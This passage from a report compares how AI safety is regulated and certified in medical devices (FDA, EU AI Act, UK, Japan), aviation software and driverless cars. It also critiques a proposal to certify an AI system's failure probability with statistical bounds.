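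Unlike a human candidate, software can be tested on 100,000 questions. This makes it practical to test each dangerous task against its own limit instead of sampling a few tasks and inferring the rest. The FDA's version would still allow this because it would tie the tests to a device's intended use. A licence to practise medicine in general would be much harder to justify.

The Congressional Research Service notes that some have gone further and suggested regulating generative AI more like a health care provider than a device. That would require a new legal framework, whereas the FDA's paper adapts the analogy to device regulation.

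### Objections to the FDA's paper

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. Lenz also likens the two axes to an international risk management standard that considers the probability and severity of harm. This is largely right, but the criticism is mild because makers and reviewers already know how to use familiar methods, and a list of ten elements at least makes it easier to notice when a maker has omitted one.

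Lenz's other objection, which matters more to a safety claim, is that the paper discusses standards for measuring a device but not how a maker should derive the requirements that determine whether it passes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies a similar gap. The FDA does not specify how much evidence each region of the risk grid would need, or how the grid corresponds to Classes I to III. Someone must decide how many misses are tolerable before a device that recognises 93% of emergencies can pass or fail.

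In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports classifying devices by independence and consequence, but wants the FDA to refine the scheme and use it to guide what evidence it expects. The Chamber warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products or discourage investment. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice differed widely.

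It is unclear whether the FDA can act on its ideas without new legislation. Lenz thinks the premarket proposals fit within existing processes but the postmarket ones may require new powers. The FDA has said that postmarket data could sometimes fill gaps in premarket evidence, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to allow this. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes an earlier disagreement in which AdvaMed considered the agency's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways.

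Congress told the FDA to report any changes to its powers needed to oversee AI devices after they enter use. In October 2026 a senator released a draft bill that would give the agency new authority over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

Formal rules may be slow to arrive. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but important guidance came only years later. However, the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include a draft on generative AI, so rules on this topic may come faster.

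### The European Union's two sets of rules

In the EU, AI for medicine comes under both device law and the AI Act of 2024. The Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least Class IIa, the second-lowest of its four main classes. A notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess products, must review such software. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk under the AI Act if device law requires this review, so most diagnostic AI counts as high-risk.

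For such systems, the Act requires training and test data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must have statistical properties that suit the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and must reflect the setting of use, including its geography where that matters. A maker that trained its system on patients in one country would have to consider whether the results apply in another.

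The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the maker must state in the instructions for use, but it sets no numerical limit on errors. Makers must also define measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, then test against them. Such a threshold resembles a task-level limit, but the maker proposes the number, and the notified body has to judge whether it is strict enough.

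The Act is firmer on subgroups than the FDA's draft. A maker's technical documentation must include both the overall expected accuracy and the accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom the system is meant to be used. But the Act does not specify how many people each group needs, so a maker could report an accuracy based on eight patients. The requirement also refers to groups of people, so it is less clear whether a maker must report separate results for a particular scanner or a subtle type of fracture.

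The Act lets makers combine its paperwork with the paperwork device law already requires, and one assessment can cover both. Device law also requires the maker to show, through a clinical evaluation, that the benefits outweigh the risks. An accurate system could meet the Act's technical requirements and still fail the clinical evaluation if its output did not help patients.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. A 2026 amendment postponed their start for these devices from August 2027 to August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed revising device law so that the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Until the duties take effect, EU makers must satisfy device law, which requires clinical evidence but likewise sets no general limit on an AI system's error rate.

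### The United Kingdom, Japan and what the public can see

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices sold in Great Britain, where the EU's AI Act does not apply. In September 2025, it launched a national commission to advise on rules for AI in health care. At a conference in Boston in October 2026, British and American officials were still discussing how to develop frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

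A regulator may receive subgroup results that never reach the hospitals that buy a device. In a review of AI medical devices in Japan, no product had results reported by age, sex or ethnicity. The makers may have calculated them, but a Japanese hospital with mostly elderly patients could not have learned from the reports whether a device works as well for older patients as for younger ones. Subgroup results were also missing from most of the US device trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found.

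The FDA's 2025 draft includes an example of a public summary with a model card, which is a short, standardized description of an AI model. Such a card would be most useful if it gave the number of cases and errors in each important group, not just a percentage. A hospital could then calculate the uncertainty and reweight the results to match its own patients. It could also see whether a finding of "no difference between groups" was based on as few as eight people.

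## How aviation and road vehicles are certified

Aviation regulators set limits on how often each function of an aircraft may fail, with stricter limits for worse failures, whereas medical device law lets the maker propose the failure rate. The limit for the worst failures is too low for any test to confirm, so much of the evidence concerns how engineers designed and checked the system. Developers of driverless cars have no such set of limits and rely instead on stated operating conditions, a written argument for safety and, increasingly, mileage.

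### A limit for each function

Engineers start by listing what the aircraft has to do, such as display its airspeed or move its control surfaces. They work out what would happen if each function failed and rate the severity. A blank airspeed display is usually less dangerous than one that shows a believable wrong speed, so they rate those two failures separately. The severity then determines the highest acceptable failure rate and, for software, an assurance level. For large aircraft the scheme looks like this:

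| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Much heavier crew workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly heavier crew workload | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |

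The objectives for aircraft software come from DO-178C, the industry's main software standard, and include checking that the tests exercise every part of the code. Each aircraft function has its own failure limit, so a very reliable cabin-lighting system cannot make up for an unreliable flight-control system, as it could if their reliability scores were averaged.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

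Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one per billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years, by the rule of three. Ten thousand copies running continuously would need 34 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) used a limit ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A unit that just met this limit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure.

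The obstacle is the limit on failures per hour, rather than a shortage of computing power. According to *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), 4.61 million passed tests are enough to claim, with 99% confidence, a failure rate of at most one in a million per test. The paper's simple setup ran 320 tests per second on one processor core, so it could run that many in four hours. But a flight-control program may process ten inputs a second, and at one failure per million inputs it would fail about every 28 hours.

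Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, each testable in a tenth of a second, could meet their limit after about 16 months of testing. They add that the tester must check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program.

Another idea is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend line to data from six experimental programs. Even if the trend held, the last fault that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that scientific grounds support only relatively modest claims of reliability.

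### Design evidence and redundancy

Aviation certification uses evidence about the software's design. Developers trace each high-level requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they look for code that doesn't trace back to any requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in a 2024 concept paper that safety assessments generally do not quantify the reliability of conventional software. EASA treats hardware as subject to random failure, but accepts a recognised development process as adequate protection against software errors.

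Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer a theory of how such evidence could support a claim about failures. Let c be the probability that the software contains no faults, and q the chance that it fails on any one flight if it does contain some. The probability that it completes n flights without failing is then

c + (1 − c)(1 − q)^n

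If c, the probability that the software is fault-free, is 0.99, the chance that it never fails stays at or above 99%, however many flights there are. For comparison, a fleet that flies 100 million hours at a failure rate of one in a billion per hour has about a 90% chance of never having a failure. The difficulty is justifying the 0.99. Rushby and colleagues proposed experiments to test the theory, because nobody had measured how much confidence a standard's objectives provide that software is fault-free.

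*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a 2011 paper for the claim that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. But tracing code to requirements cannot show that the requirements are right. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down, as its designers had specified.

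Redundancy protects well against hardware failures because separate units with separate power supplies tend to fail independently. Engineers have tried the same with software by having separate teams write three versions and using the majority output. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two or more fail together on about three in a trillion. Butler and Finelli show that this benefit depends on independence. At one input per second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as 1% if they don't.

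In one experiment, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Testing is a poor way to detect this problem. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would probably not reveal it. The same caution about assuming independence applies to a hospital that uses two AI readers, or an AI reader and a radiologist who has seen its output.

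### Learned models in aircraft

This method fits a trained model poorly. A developer can write the requirement "detect the runway", but cannot trace it to particular numbers among the millions in a neural network. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that it may be hard to describe such systems' behaviour fully by breaking requirements down in the usual way. Researchers have mathematically proved properties of a collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons, but Levy and Perl report that the methods become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons.

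EASA's approach is learning assurance, which shifts scrutiny from the code to the data and training process. The developer defines an operational design domain, the conditions in which the learned component is meant to work, and shows that the training and test data cover it. The developer must also show that the model performs well on unseen data and stays reliable throughout the domain.

In the 2024 paper, EASA also asks for performance measures that give an empirical probability for each failure mode relevant to safety. This departs from practice for conventional software and is much closer to task-level validation than an overall accuracy figure is. The system must detect inputs outside the domain and still ensure safe operation, which EASA acknowledges is much harder for images than for a few sensor readings. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*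 (2025) notes that developers get no further guidance on how to define these domains.

For now, EASA will not accept learned components at levels A or B, so they cannot perform the functions with the strictest failure limits. It restricts unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, to level D. Showing by testing alone that a component meets even the level C limit of one failure in 100,000 hours would take 300,000 failure-free hours, or about four months with 100 units running continuously.

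None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and was still preparing its responses to the comments in September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed new issue of the concept paper that extends it to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that operate with no human present (EASA, 2026).

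The proposed rules would also prevent a certified system from learning in service. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that developers would update models offline, through a documented process. This rule would ensure that the test evidence still applies to the model in flight.

### Operating conditions and safety cases on the road

A driverless taxi's operational design domain might cover certain streets in one city, up to a stated speed, by day or night but not in snow. The car must not drive itself outside those conditions, so it must recognise when it is leaving them and have a safe fallback, such as pulling over. A narrow domain is easier to test because it contains fewer kinds of situation, but the evidence does not extend to another city.

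A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. It breaks that claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. The claim that a self-driving taxi is safe in a particular district might depend on claims about detecting pedestrians, yielding at junctions, handling a failed sensor and stopping when the weather changes. Test results by lighting and type of pedestrian could support the claim about detecting pedestrians. A fault-injection test, in which engineers disable a sensor on purpose, could support the claim about handling a failed sensor.

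The structure of a safety case makes gaps easier to see, since a reviewer can ask what supports each claim. But the developer chooses the claims, and the argument will not cover a hazard that nobody thought of. A safety case therefore also needs evidence from driving on the road.

### What driverless mileage can show

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how much driving such evidence would take. They used US rates for human drivers and 95% confidence:

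| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one to show a rate no worse | Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

A test fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. At the time, this was a strong argument that developers could not prove their cars safe through test driving before launch.

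Commercial fleets have since driven enough miles to compare their rates of common crashes with those of human drivers. In 2025 researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with human crash rates on similar roads. The driverless cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with a reported injury, crashes that set off an airbag and crashes with a suspected serious injury.

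The researchers also divided injury crashes into 11 types. The rate was clearly lower for six of them: collisions between vehicles at intersections, single-vehicle crashes, secondary crashes, and crashes with pedestrians, with cyclists and with motorcyclists. The largest reduction was 96% (95% interval 87% to 99%), for collisions between vehicles at intersections. The data were inconclusive for the other five types, although none showed a significant increase.

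The fleet's 56.7 million miles were too few to show much about deaths. Human drivers at the average US rate would have about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so they would have none more than half the time. The fleet has driven much further since, which makes comparing deaths more feasible. Company employees wrote the study, and its result depends on how well they matched the human figures to the fleet's streets and vehicles.

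A fleet with a low crash rate can also have a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Passing a stopped school bus puts children at risk, but it seldom causes a crash, so it would barely affect crash statistics.

### A proposal to certify a failure probability

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want to bring aviation's numerical limits to AI in general. Their April 2026 proposal has two stages. First, a public authority fixes an acceptable failure probability δ and an input domain ε, the range of variation in which the system must behave stably. The developer then uses a statistical tool to find an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than δ. The tool works without access to the model's internals, in five steps:

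1. Draw a sample of inputs from one category, such as images of pedestrians, and keep those that the model classifies correctly.
2. Alter each image at random many times within ε, for example by adding glare, and record the highest score that the model gives to any wrong answer.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If not, apply a mathematical transformation and test again.
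4. From the fitted curve, calculate the probability that an altered image pushes a wrong answer's score over a set threshold.
5. Average these probabilities over all the images, and add a margin for sampling error using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of values between 0 and 1.

Levy and Perl use the example of an automatic emergency braking system that must detect pedestrians and may fail at most once in a billion operating hours. They divide this risk among glare, lens damage and electronic noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. They describe the procedure but report no measured failure rate for a braking system.

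The numbers suggest that no developer could complete it. With n images and confidence 1 − α, Hoeffding's margin is

√(ln(1/α) / (2n))

For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, n must be about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, while the ordinary zero-failure bound would need 4.6 × 10⁹. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bound is conservative, and count it as an advantage that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance. Their limit is per hour, but the tool calculates a probability per altered image, so the developer would still have to convert between the two.

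The normality assumption is equally hard to defend at this level. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to a score about six standard deviations above the mean, but a sample of 1,000 altered images seldom contains one beyond three and a half. A test on those samples can confirm that the middle of the curve looks normal, but it provides almost no evidence about the tail. In one check on a language model with random typing errors in its input, the method estimated 94.44% robustness, while the true figure was 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is 1.7 million times the braking limit.

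If the scores are not normally distributed, the developer can narrow ε until they are, or test every possible input, which is rarely feasible. For language models, Levy and Perl suggest testing with substitutions of similar meaning instead of random typing errors. This could make the scores normally distributed, but the test would no longer cover the typing errors that hospital staff make.

A more basic problem is that the tool's first step keeps only images the model already classifies correctly, so the tool measures how stable the right answers are. If a braking system missed every wheelchair user in clear daylight, the tool would remove those images from the test, and the system could still pass.

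Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certificate does not cover inputs outside the domain, and they assign those inputs to a monitor that would bring the car to a safe state. But they set no limit on how often the monitor may fail. If the car leaves its domain in one hour per million, and the monitor misses one in a thousand of those cases with fatal results, those cases alone use up the one-in-a-billion allowance.

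The first stage is worth keeping even if the tool is dropped, because it requires someone other than the developer to publicly state a tolerable failure rate before testing starts. Neither the FDA nor the EU's AI Act requires this. Once that rate is set, a regulator could accept simpler evidence, such as error counts on independent cases.

### What carries over to medicine

Medicine could adopt aviation's starting point with little change. A manufacturer could list the ways each function might fail, have clinicians rate the harm from each failure, and collect evidence in proportion to that harm. An AI that clears patients without a human reader would then have to meet a far stricter limit on missed cases than one that reorders a radiologist's queue.

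Operating conditions are harder to specify for medical software than for cars. A car can detect rain or check a map to determine whether it should drive. Medical software can check a patient's age and the make of scanner, but it often cannot check the condition that matters most, such as whether the patient has a rare aggressive cancer, because recognising that cancer is its task. Some conditions are also hard to anticipate. Nobody would have thought to list "no chest drain" until an audit revealed the problem. Stating the operating conditions helps exclude unsuitable scans, but the software still has to be tested on difficult cases that meet those conditions.

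Medicine also lacks a safe state like stopping a car by the kerb. If the software gives no answer, a patient with sepsis still needs treatment, and a clinician, who also makes mistakes, must decide. In the Swedish mammography trial, standard double reading found 73.8% of cancers. Requiring near-perfect software could therefore deny patients an improvement on current care. EASA's general principle, that a system with AI should be at least as safe as the conventional one it replaces, is a more sensible standard here than one failure in a billion. The software has to meet that standard for each important group, because it can outperform clinicians overall and still miss more of the aggressive cancers than they do.

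Testing can also check limits of a few per cent, since a 5% limit requires only 59 error-free cases. Medical software that reads images resembles the slow systems that Butler and Finelli considered testable, because a computer can process stored scans much faster than a clinic produces them.
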